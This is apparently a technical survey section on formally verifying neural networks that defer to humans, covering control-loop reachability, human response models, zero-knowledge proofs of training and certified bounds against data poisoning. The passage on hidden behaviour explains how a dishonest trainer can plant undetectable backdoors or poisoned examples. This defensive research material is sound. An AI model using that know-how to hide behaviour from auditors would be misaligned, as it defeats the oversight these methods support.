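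These guarantees hold only if the test data represent the conditions of use. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that later operates in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) proposes resynthesising the controller during operation. This could help with gradual changes, but the system would still first need enough new labelled data to estimate the error rates.

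### Proofs about a network inside a control loop

A stricter method analyses the actual network together with the physics of the process and covers every starting state in a given set. A reachability tool bounds the network's outputs over that set, calculates a set containing every state the process could reach by the next control step, and repeats this until the end of the period. Each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the bounds can become too loose to prove anything.

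*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition for such tools, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise controller, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, which then brakes. The tools had to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. All four succeeded, taking 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

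Other problems were much harder. For a small drone with 12 state variables, one tool needed 33 seconds and another 58 minutes, while a third could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem in which the speed limit depends on distance. On a navigation task, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to be robust.

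The choice of model can also change whether a controller passes verification. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range in time when the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and the same controller fails under that model.

Each network has at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. A network that reads camera images far exceeds these limits, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates instead. None of the benchmarks contains a deferral gate, but one, VerticalCAS, includes a human pilot. Every second, its networks advise the pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from the range that fits the advice. The tools checked two fixed ways of making this choice.

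| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Pilot chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| −22.5 | Proved safe | Unsafe |
| −25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| −28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

At −22.5, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another. Even the worst pilot in the benchmark follows all advice immediately, so the proofs do not cover pilots who hesitate.

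### Human limits as assumptions

A proof about a handover should therefore include its assumptions about the human, using measured values where possible. A distribution of response delays is more useful than a single figure such as six seconds. If 90% of drivers respond within six seconds and 98% within ten, an alert at 150 metres is too late for 10% of drivers, and one at 250 metres is too late for 2%.

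A system can also predict the individual driver's delay. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu discuss a network that classifies reaction time as slow, medium or fast, and show how a verifier can rule out a specific mistake for all inputs in a region around a given one. For a handover, the mistake to rule out is classifying a slow driver as fast. They suggest that the verified regions could also serve as run-time guards.

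Deferring loses its value when the human errs too often, so the model should also include the human's error rate on deferred cases, which are often the hardest. For example, a model of the hospital in the ARDS study should assume that doctors are wrong on about 30% of deferrals.

A driver who has watched a car steer correctly for months may over-trust it and stop paying attention, so a better network could make the driver slower to respond. A model can represent this by making attentiveness part of the state and letting it decline between alerts. According to Calinescu and colleagues, a UN regulation requires certain automated cars to establish, within 30 seconds of a driver losing concentration, that the driver is unavailable. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 750 metres in that time, so the system has to monitor the driver continuously, not only after it defers.

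Frequent deferrals can also overload the human. Suppose one remote operator supervises 20 vehicles, each vehicle defers once an hour, and a deferral takes two minutes on average. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If deferrals arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of four minutes. If a stricter threshold raises the number of deferrals by 40%, the average wait becomes 28 minutes. If fog makes all 20 vehicles defer at once, the last one waits about 38 minutes. The human's delay depends on the threshold, so an engineer who changes the threshold has to repeat the analysis.

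### When nobody answers

A software agent that gets no answer can often just pause, but a moving car needs a fallback, such as braking to a stop. The fallback also changes the deadline for the alert. If the car waits T seconds for the driver and then brakes at a rate a from speed v, the clear distance d at the moment of the alert must satisfy:

d ≥ v·T + v²/(2a)

If a car travelling at 25 metres per second waits six seconds for the driver to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 150 + 62.5, or 212.5 metres, to stop. An alert at 150 metres is early enough for a driver who responds within six seconds, but if the driver doesn't respond, it is too late for the car to stop. With 180 metres of clear road, the car can wait only 4.7 seconds before it has to brake.

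The fallback needs its own proof because it operates in the conditions that made the main system defer. If it uses the same camera and network to find a place to stop, fog that caused the deferral may also make the fallback fail. The proof has to cover every state in which the gate can defer, including states where stopping is dangerous, such as when a lorry is following too closely. It also has to cover a driver taking the wheel while the car is already braking. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, stopping takes 312.5 metres, so the proof must specify the range of road conditions it assumes.

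A fallback that only brakes in a straight line has few inputs, such as speed and the distance to the car ahead, so it is closer to the systems that reachability tools can already handle. Its failure rate then enters the model of the whole handover. Let r be the probability that the driver does not respond in time, f the probability that the fallback fails, and w the probability that a driver who responds makes a harmful mistake. The chance of harm per deferral is:

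r·f + (1 − r)·w

If r is 10%, f is 5% and w is 1%, the chance of harm is 1.4%. An engineer who doesn't know r can calculate which values of r are acceptable. With the same f and w, the chance of harm is below 2% if r is below 25%, and a study of real drivers can test whether it is.

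## Proving that training was carried out as declared

Checks on a finished network cover only part of its behaviour. A verifier can prove that the system defers in regions someone has defined, and a sample of cases can bound its error rate in one population. For everything else, people rely on what they know about the training. For example, a hospital might trust a deferring system because its maker reports training it on X-rays from 20 hospitals, with a loss that counts the doctor's errors as well as the network's.

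The hospital usually can't check this account. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, point out that customers have no evidence that a deployed model came from the stated data and settings. A dishonest provider could write the weights by hand, add unauthorised data or skip part of the training, and even an honest one could have a bug in its code. The maker's account therefore needs two separate proofs, one that the training code computes the intended algorithm and another that running this code on the declared data produced the deployed weights.

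### Proving that the code computes the right gradients

At each step of training, the program calculates the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through every layer. A mistake in this code may not cause a crash. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, observe that it can go unnoticed indefinitely because noisy data or a poor choice of model can produce the same symptoms.

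"Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics" describes training code written in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. One of its examples is the softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), a smooth relative of ReLU. Suppose a programmer enters its derivative as 1/(1 + e^x) and tries to prove it correct for every x. Lean applies the rules of calculus and leaves the programmer to prove that 1/(1 + e^x) equals e^x/(1 + e^x), which is false. The second expression is the correct derivative. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake because both formulas give 0.5 there. At x = 3 they give 0.047 and 0.953.

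Selsam and colleagues used this method to build Certigrad, a system for training models that draw random numbers as they run. Its main theorem is that the gradients are unbiased, meaning that their average over the random draws equals the true gradient of the expected loss. They found two mistakes in a faster version of the code while proving it equivalent to a simple one. On handwritten digits, a model trained with Certigrad performed as well as one trained with TensorFlow, a standard library, and training took only 7% longer.

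The proof depends on mathematical facts that Selsam and colleagues assumed, and one false assumption could make it worthless. For example, assuming that x/x is always 1, without excluding x = 0, is enough to prove that 0 equals 1. The theorem is also about exact real numbers, but to run the program they replaced these with floating-point numbers and used Eigen, a fast matrix library they had not verified.

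### What TorchLean proves and what it trusts

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to more kinds of network. It turns a network into a graph of operations with one mathematical definition, used for both training and verification. Engineers usually export a trained network to another format before verifying it, and the exported version may compute something slightly different.

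George and colleagues prove that backpropagation gives the exact derivative of any graph if the rule for each operation is correct. They then prove these rules for individual operations.

| Part of training | Machine-checked | Trusted or not yet proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of smooth operations | Matrix products, convolution, softmax and common losses | Complete GPT-style models |
| Gradients of ReLU | Correct when no ReLU has an input of exactly 0 | The value the program uses at 0 |
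| 32-bit arithmetic | A bit-level model matches exact calculation followed by rounding, if no value overflows or becomes invalid | That real processors match the model |
| Execution on graphics processors | None of the code | All of the code |

The exception for ReLU exists because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of 0, so it has no derivative there. Inputs of exactly 0 can be common. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network, both ReLUs in the second layer receive 0 whenever x1 is negative and larger in absolute value than x2. The program then sets the slope by a fixed convention, which the theorem about derivatives does not cover.

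Modelling the arithmetic exactly is also slow. In an experiment with a small neural controller, one stage of training took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. A large network would have to train on a graphics processor, where the low-level code is assumed to be correct.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches a low loss, even if every gradient is correct. It also doesn't show that anyone used this code to produce a particular set of weights, because it applies to the code in general.

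### Repeating the run

An auditor could check the weights by repeating the training and comparing the results. But this takes as much computing as the original run and requires the training data, which a hospital, for example, may be unable to share. The results may also not match even if the trainer is honest. Melissaris and colleagues note that floating-point results can vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so there is no unique sequence of intermediate results to check against.

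Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets an auditor check training without repeating all of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the examples used in each interval. The auditor repeats some of the intervals and checks that each one ends close to the next saved weights.

Repeating randomly chosen intervals of a training run provides much weaker assurance than a mathematical proof. If a run has 100 intervals and the auditor repeats five, a trainer who faked one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The auditor also has to tolerate small rounding differences, and a dishonest trainer may be able to hide deliberate changes within that tolerance. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) notes that later analyses considered trainers who keep incomplete logs or select which saved weights to show.

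### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Cryptographers call these parties the prover and the verifier. Here the prover is the trainer. The verifier is whoever checks the proof, such as a regulator, and not a tool like α,β-CROWN, so "auditor" is a clearer name. A proof of training has four steps:

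1. The trainer publishes a commitment to the dataset and another to the final weights. A commitment is a short code calculated from the secret data and a random number. It reveals nothing about the data, but the trainer cannot later find different data that fit the same code.
2. The two parties agree on the training program, including the network's architecture, the loss and the number of steps.
3. The trainer runs the program, writes every operation as an equation, and records all the intermediate values.
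4. The trainer produces a proof that the committed data and weights, together with these intermediate values, satisfy every equation. The auditor checks the proof without seeing any of them.

Suppose a model has one weight w, predicts w·x, and has a loss of (w·x − y)². The secret training example is x = 2 and y = 6, the weight starts at 1, and each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient. One step of training consists of four equations:

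- prediction: p = w·x = 2
- error: e = p − y = −4
- gradient: g = 2·x·e = −16
- new weight: 10·w′ = 10·w − g = 26, so w′ = 2.6

The proof shows that the trainer knows values that satisfy all four equations and match the commitments. If the trainer claimed a new weight of 3, the last equation would not hold. In a real network, each step has millions of equations, and more equations have to connect the end of one step to the start of the next.

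The auditor can check so many equations quickly because the proof system encodes them as polynomials over a very large set of numbers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point almost certainly exposes a false claim.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so 99 + 5 gives 3 if the limit is 101. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer could cause such overflows to make a false model pass, so their system checks that values stay within range. Their proofs are for XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees. They had to rewrite it without floating-point numbers, which changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

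### What three systems prove and what they cost

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, developed Kaizen, a system that proves that running the declared algorithm on the committed data produced the committed weights. The proof covers complete steps of gradient descent, including backpropagation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each training step for an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

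Akgül and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving only fine-tuning, in which a trainer adapts an existing language model. They use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The proof shows that the declared fine-tuning program turned a public starting model into the released one, using data that match the commitment. It doesn't cover the training of the starting model, where most of the system's behaviour may originate.

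The paper reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours to prove. These figures need independent confirmation, especially since the paper also contains long passages on unrelated topics such as eavesdropping through Wi-Fi. The proof requires approximate arithmetic, which reportedly raised the expected calibration error by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. An engineer should therefore set the deferral threshold using the model that the provable program produces, not an ordinary version.

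Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves how a model scores on a test, although its name is short for "zero knowledge proof of training". The auditor first decides how to score the model, and the trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, and the trainer proves what score the committed weights achieve on it. The proof does not show that any training took place, so weights copied from another company would pass just as well.

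zkLLMPoT can handle much larger models because it leaves out training. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up benchmarks of individual operations on synthetic numbers to get these estimates, so a complete proof could take longer.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
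|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | The declared training on committed data produced these weights | Image network, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | 0.13 seconds |
| Verifiable fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | The declared fine-tuning of a public model produced the released model | Language model with LoRA at rank 8 or 16 | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds |
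| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | These weights achieve a stated score on text the auditor chose | Language models, up to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds per test from 1.1 billion parameters up | Under 0.5 seconds |

zkLLMPoT's statement may be the most useful of the three for deferral. An auditor could choose a score that records whether the system acts on a case and whether its answer is right. The auditor would choose the cases only after the commitment, so the trainer could not tune the weights to them. Certifying a risk below 5% takes 59 error-free cases. At 41 to 59 seconds per proof, proving them all would take between 40 minutes and an hour, plus the time to commit to the intermediate values. But the proof applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole-number form, so someone must also check that the deployed version makes the same decisions.

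*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final model is close to the best possible one for its loss, instead of proving every training step. This suits logistic regression, whose usual loss has no local minima worse than the global one. A deep network can have many very different sets of weights with nearly the same loss, so a low loss would be weak evidence of which set the training produced.

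### What the commitment leaves open

All these proofs take the committed data as given. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between proving that a program ran correctly and knowing that its input was true. For example, a cryptographic system can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. A proof of training can show that a label was in the dataset, but not that the diagnosis was right. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proves claims about a model relative to a committed dataset, assumes that the dataset is authentic, so it excludes attacks in which the provider forges the data.

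A trainer could also remove every ambiguous X-ray before committing to the dataset. The proof of training would be valid, but the network could not have learned what an ambiguous X-ray looks like. Or the trainer could run the program 20 times with different random seeds and submit a proof only for the most convenient result. Agreeing on the seed in advance would prevent this, as long as the trainer could not predict it while preparing the data.

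A proof of training can still support other evidence about deferral. The Clopper-Pearson certificate requires test cases that played no part in training, and users normally have to trust the maker on this. With a cryptographic commitment to the training data, the trainer could prove that the data included none of the test X-rays. Melissaris and colleagues mention a similar use, in which a provider proves that it excluded copyrighted material.

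### A faithful run can produce a network that does not defer

Even if the code is correct and the declared run took place, the network can still be confidently wrong. One example is a model with a single weight w, whose logits are w·x for class A and 0 for class B. The system defers when confidence is below 80%. The two training examples are x = 1 with label A and x = −1 with label B. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which here equals ln(1 + e^−w).

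The gradient is −1/(1 + e^w). If w starts at 0 and each step subtracts the full gradient, w rises to 0.5, 0.88, 1.17, 1.41 and 1.60. After five steps the model classifies both examples correctly with 83% confidence, so the system acts on them. At x = 10 its confidence in class A is above 99.9999%. If the correct class there is B, the system acts on a wrong answer when it should have deferred.

A proof assistant could confirm the gradient formula, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm all five steps. Neither proof would reveal the mistake, because nothing in the loss or the data concerns x = 10. More training would make the mistake worse, since the gradient is always negative and so w keeps rising.

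A designer could add a term to the loss that penalises confidence at x = 10. A proof of training would then show that the program applied the penalty, but not that the penalty was strong enough to bring confidence below 80%. Evaluating the finished network once at x = 10 would show whether confidence there is below 80%, and a verifier could check this for a whole region around x = 10. Likewise, proving that a program used Mozannar and Sontag's consistent loss would not show that the resulting network defers correctly.

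### Hidden behaviour and the limits of testing

The example assumes an honest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can leave hidden behaviour in a network that no efficient test can find. However extensive the testing, a system might therefore defer to humans on every ambiguous test case and still act on an ambiguous case that someone has altered in a secret way.

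Despite this result, the statistical certificate still bounds the error rate on similar random cases. But it never covered deliberately chosen inputs, and someone who knows about the hidden behaviour can trigger it at will. Tests of the network alone are therefore weak evidence when the trainer might gain from a wrong decision, or might sell the secret to someone who would.

If a sound verifier proves that the system defers throughout a region, no hidden exception exists there. If the verifier times out, an exception may still exist. An engineer might be reassured that a long search found no counterexample if the trainer is honest, but this should count for very little if the trainer is dishonest and may have made the counterexample hard to find.

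A proof of training prevents a dishonest trainer from altering the weights after the declared run without detection, because the altered weights would not match the proof. The trainer could still manipulate the program, the data or the random numbers. An auditor can read the program, and can supply the random numbers after the trainer has committed to the data. The data are harder to control because a few altered examples among millions may look ordinary. Ruling out their effect would require a bound that holds for every network that training could produce from altered data.

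## Proving properties of every network that training could produce

If some training examples may be wrong or altered, one way to rule out their effect is to prove that the network would defer as required whatever those examples contained. Such a proof covers a whole set of possible training runs. Let U be the region where the system must defer. Let M(D, s) be the weights that training produces from a dataset D and a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The new claim has two more quantifiers than a claim about one network with weights θ:

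- One network: ∀x ∈ U: conf(x, θ) < τ
- Every network that training could produce: ∀D ∈ F, ∀s ∈ S, ∀x ∈ U: conf(x, M(D, s)) < τ

F is the set of allowed datasets, such as every version of the declared dataset with up to ten labels changed, and S is the set of allowed seeds. The same formula covers an update if D is the fine-tuning data and training starts from the released weights.

Proving a property for every network that training could produce is at least as hard as proving it for any one of them, because the first proof implies the second. The broader proof is unnecessary for a single release that a verifier can handle, since a proof about the final weights holds however the network was trained. It is useful when the maker will retrain the network often, or when patients may later withdraw their data.

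Training a network on every allowed dataset is rarely possible. With only 128 examples and two classes, there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ ways to flip ten labels. If the inputs can also change slightly, the number of datasets is infinite.

### Reachable parameter sets

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) avoid this search by bounding the weights. Both compute a reachable parameter set, which contains all the weights that training on any allowed dataset could produce. If every network in this set defers on U, so does every network that training could produce. The set may also contain weights that training could not produce, so the method is sound but incomplete.

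The basic version keeps a range for each weight, which at the start contains only the initial value. For each batch of examples, the program then does the following:

1. It bounds the network's outputs on each example, over all weights in the current ranges and all allowed changes to the example.
2. It carries these bounds backwards through the chain rule to get a range for each gradient.
3. It combines the gradient ranges into a range for the average gradient, taking into account how many examples may differ.
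4. It subtracts the step size times this range from the range of each weight.

Suppose a batch has four examples, whose gradients for one weight are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3. Removing one example can lower it to 2 or raise it to 3.67. Replacing an example with an arbitrary one could change the average without limit, so Sosnin and colleagues require training to clip each gradient. If each gradient is clipped to between −10 and 10, one replacement can bring the average to anywhere from −1 to 5.25. In a batch of 4,000 examples, the same clipping means one replacement can change the average by at most 0.005, so larger batches give tighter bounds.

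The calculation picks the worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker would have to alter the same examples for all weights. This makes the result looser but still sound.

Neither method covers a set of seeds. Sosnin and colleagues fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the step size. They say that relaxing these assumptions is possible but would take more computation and weaken the guarantees. The seed can greatly affect how many test points have a guarantee. When Lorenz and colleagues allowed large changes to the data and repeated the calculation with ten seeds, the share averaged 36.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points.

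An engineer could train 59 networks, each with a random seed, and run a verifier on each. If all of them pass, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of seeds produce a network that fails.

### Two training steps by hand

A model with one weight shows where the slack comes from. It predicts w·x, and its only training example has x = 1 and a target y somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is w − y. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5.

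After one step, w is 0.5·y, which lies between 0.45 and 0.55. After two steps it is 0.75·y, so the true range is 0.675 to 0.825.

Interval arithmetic gives the same result for the first step. For the second, it bounds the gradient between −0.65 (lowest w, highest y) and −0.35 (highest w, lowest y). Subtracting half the gradient's range from the range of w gives 0.625 to 0.875. This is too wide because the calculation treats the w in the gradient and the w it updates as independent, and also lets y change between steps.

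The slack can make a deferral proof fail. Suppose a system uses w·x as the gap between two logits and defers when the gap is below 1.386, which corresponds to 80% confidence. At x = 1.6, the true gap is at most 1.32, so the system defers for every allowed target. The interval bound on the gap is 1.40, which is above the threshold, so it can't prove that the system defers.

More steps make the problem much worse. The width of the true range of w never exceeds 0.2, but the width of the computed range is 0.2·(1.5ᵗ − 1) after t steps, which is 11.3 after ten steps and 665 after 20. After three steps, the computed range runs from 0.64 to 1.11 and overlaps the possible targets, so the calculation can no longer determine whether w should rise or fall. Lorenz and colleagues prove that the computed range can never shrink, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths. They also find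 that their calculation can start to diverge once the range of weights includes the optimum.

In this model, rewriting the update w − 0.5·(w − y) as 0.5·w + 0.5·y removes the slack, because w then appears only once. The gradients of real networks rarely simplify this way. An optimiser can instead treat the whole training run as one problem and keep track of which values are the same.

Sosnin and colleagues tried this on a model with ten weights, trained for 14 batches on 128 points, any one of which could have the wrong label. They added up the widths of all the weights' ranges. Interval arithmetic gave a total of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds, while exact optimisation over the whole run gave 15.3 in 54 minutes. When they solved each batch exactly but passed only ranges to the next one, the total was 198.5. Much of the extra width therefore comes from losing the connections between batches.

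### Guarantees achieved so far

Interval arithmetic is the only version that has reached neural networks of any size, and its guarantees are still modest.

| Work | Data | Part trained | Allowed changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | 1,000 points in two interleaved half-circles | Three-layer network | Every coordinate of every training and test point, by up to 0.001 | Correct class on 75% of test points |
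| Lorenz and colleagues | 9,831 images of the digits 1 and 7 | Three-layer network | Every pixel of every training and test image, by up to 0.0001 | Correct class on 60% of test images |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | Small changes to all 10,000 examples in a batch | A useful limit on the mean squared error |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Retinal scans | Last layer of a small image network | Fewer than 600 wrong labels in a batch of 6,000 | Accuracy above that of the network before fine-tuning |

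Random guessing would be right about half the time on the two-class problems, so 60% is a weak guarantee. The retinal result is stronger partly because most of the network stayed fixed. Sosnin and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles, and bounded its error when some labels may be wrong. They report that wider and deeper networks have looser bounds, and that a meaningful guarantee often requires larger batches or fewer passes through the data.

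None of these results is about deferral, but the method can be applied to any property of the weights. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved the underlying theorem in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* for any attacker's objective, including making the system act when it should defer.

Deferral may be provable even when the predicted class is not. Suppose the reachable weights allow logit A minus logit B to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.9 on some X-ray. Some allowed datasets might then produce a network that gives A the higher logit, and others a network that gives B the higher logit. But the gap between the logits is always below 1.386, so all of these networks defer.

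Deep partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, makes such guarantees easier to obtain by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a network on each and taking a vote. Sosnin and colleagues found that its published guarantees against flipped labels on handwritten digits were stronger than their own in every scenario they compared. However, it needed 3,000 networks and about 20 hours, while their bounds took a few seconds.

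The votes could also control a deferral gate. Suppose the system acts only if at least 2,400 of the 3,000 networks agree, and on some input the leading class has 2,300 votes. If the data are split without using the labels, flipping 99 labels can change at most 99 networks. No class can then have more than 2,399 votes, so the system still defers. This argument works for networks of any size, but it requires training and running all 3,000.

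### Certified training

Lorenz and colleagues warn that readers may confuse their method with certified training, which does not account for other datasets. Certified training puts a provable bound on the network's worst-case outputs into the loss, so the optimiser lowers the bound as it adjusts the weights. GOOD, which trains for low confidence around unfamiliar images, is an example. Certified training produces a single network that should be easier to verify.

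That network still needs to be checked. The training loss averages over many examples, so it can be low even if the bound is too high on a few of them. The loss also covers only the regions around training examples, and a deferral requirement may apply to other regions.

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with several kinds of bound. They measured the share of test images for which they could prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 never leads to a wrong answer. The share was 86.8% with simple interval bounds and 70.2% with CROWN, a much tighter linear relaxation. It was 83.7% with hBox, which is provably tighter than intervals.

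Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never give a worse result. The trouble must therefore lie in the search for good weights, and they identify two causes. One is that some tight bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN, for example, bounds a ReLU from below with one of two lines, depending on whether its input range extends further below zero or above it. If the input lies between −1 and 1, it uses the horizontal line at 0, so the lower bound is 0. If the range grows to between −1 and 1.001, it switches to the line through the origin with slope 1, and the lower bound drops to −1. Gradient descent cannot account for such a jump, because the gradient describes the bound on only one side of it.

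The other cause is sensitivity, meaning the bound depends on the weights in such a complicated way that a small change to them can have an unexpected effect. Interval bounds have neither problem. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to modify the tighter methods, but fixing one property often made another worse.

Later research has found ways around the paradox. Müller and colleagues proposed in 2022 to compute interval bounds for only a small box inside the region of allowed changes, placed where an attack finds the network weakest. This constrains the network less, but the bound used in training no longer covers the whole region, so a separate verifier must check the finished network. Balauca and colleagues reported in 2024 that smoothing the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights lets tight relaxations train better networks than intervals do in many settings. An engineer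 can also use one kind of bound for training and a tighter one for the final check.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a probabilistic claim about training. It limits the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new cases minus the average loss on the training examples. Many such bounds rely on stability, which means that replacing any one training example would barely change the network's loss on other cases. The network then can't depend much on particular training examples, so its training loss should be close to its loss on new cases.

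A reachable parameter set can bound stability without training on many different datasets. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, preprint, October 2026) uses Abstract Gradient Training to bound the weights that training could reach if up to k examples were different. For each case, the paper computes the range of losses over all these weights. The width of this range limits how much the loss can change.

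These widths describe datasets near the observed one, while the bound has to hold on average over every dataset the trainer might have drawn. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore include distant datasets too, but multiply the change in loss at a distance of k replacements by e^(−βk). Let B be the largest value that results. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, they prove that

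expected gap ≤ B·exp(β·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2) + n·β²/8)

By default, β is 1/√n, which makes the exponential factor 3.85 at 95% assurance for any dataset size. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The certified change in loss averages 0.02 for up to 300 replacements, and for more replacements the only known limit is 1. The discount at 300 replacements is e⁻³, so B is 0.05 and the expected gap is at most 0.19.

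The theorem limits the expected gap, which is the average over all the datasets the trainer might have drawn, not the gap of the network that the hospital receives. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also give a bound for that network, but they describe it as considerably looser. With 10,000 examples and 95% assurance, this bound is at least 246 times the largest certified change in loss when every training example may be different. To keep the bound below 1, that change would have to be less than about 0.004, which is hardly possible for a network that has learned anything from its data.

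Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the bound on the expected gap with small networks and with classifiers trained on the outputs of larger, fixed models, including language models with one to two billion parameters. The bound was often orders of magnitude tighter than other sound bounds. It loosened as networks got deeper, for the same reason that reachable parameter sets loosen.

### Rare uncertain cases

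Even a tight bound on average loss does little to limit errors in rare cases. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 otherwise, and the average over all cases is at most 5%. If 1% of cases are uncertain, the system could get every one of them wrong and add only one percentage point to the average.

If a group makes up a share p of all cases and the average loss is at most L, the average loss within the group is at most L/p. With an overall error rate of at most 5%, the error rate in a group that makes up 10% of cases can still be as high as 50%. To guarantee an error rate below 10% in a group that makes up 1% of cases, the overall error rate would have to be below 0.1%.

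An engineer could define a loss that is 1 when the system acts on an uncertain case and 0 otherwise. This would count the right mistakes, but the average would still have to be divided by p, and experts would have to label examples as certain or uncertain. With such labels, it is simpler to draw a random sample of uncertain cases and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on how often the finished system acts on them. That bound applies to the network in use, whereas the generalisation bound applies to the training procedure and so is more useful for comparing procedures.

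### Fine-tuning and other updates

A proof about a network's old weights doesn't cover the new weights after fine-tuning, even if the property still holds. In the one-input network checked by hand, the gap is 4·|x|, so it stays below 1.386 for x between −0.3 and 0.3. If fine-tuning raises the 4 to 4.5, the gap is at most 1.35 in that range and the property still holds. If fine-tuning raises the 4 to 4.7, the gap reaches 1.41 at x = 0.3, and the system acts there instead of deferring.

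Here the property holds for every weight between 0 and 4.62. An engineer who has proved this once can accept any update that stays in the range without running the verifier again. The fine-tuning program could also enforce the range by moving the weight back to the nearest endpoint whenever a step takes it outside. Every dataset, seed and number of steps would then produce a network that defers on this region, so the engineer can prove the claim about all training outcomes without analyzing the training itself.

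For a larger network, a certified region would give a range for each weight, and the property would have to hold for every combination of values in those ranges. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) optimises such ranges. If they are too narrow, the network may be unable to learn the new task. The ranges may also include networks that never act. In the example, a weight of 0 lies in the range and makes the system defer on every input, so the region should guarantee some minimum coverage as well.

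When an update falls outside any certified region, parts of the old proof may still be useful. A 2022 method by Ugare and colleagues transfers proofs between a network and slightly changed versions of it, such as one with rounded weights. It stores sets of values at an intermediate layer that are sufficient to prove the property. In the one-input network, the system defers whenever h1 + h2 is below 0.346. If an update to the first layer raises the maximum of this sum from 0.3 to 0.33, only the new limit needs a proof, because the rest of the argument is unchanged.

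In 2023, Ugare and colleagues applied a similar idea to branch and bound. A verifier often spends much of its time finding which neurons to split, and the same splits are likely to work after a small update to the network. Their incremental verifier starts from the splits that worked on the old network. It still computes new bounds for every case, so the result is a full proof about the new weights. The old splits may not help much if the maker retrains the network from scratch.

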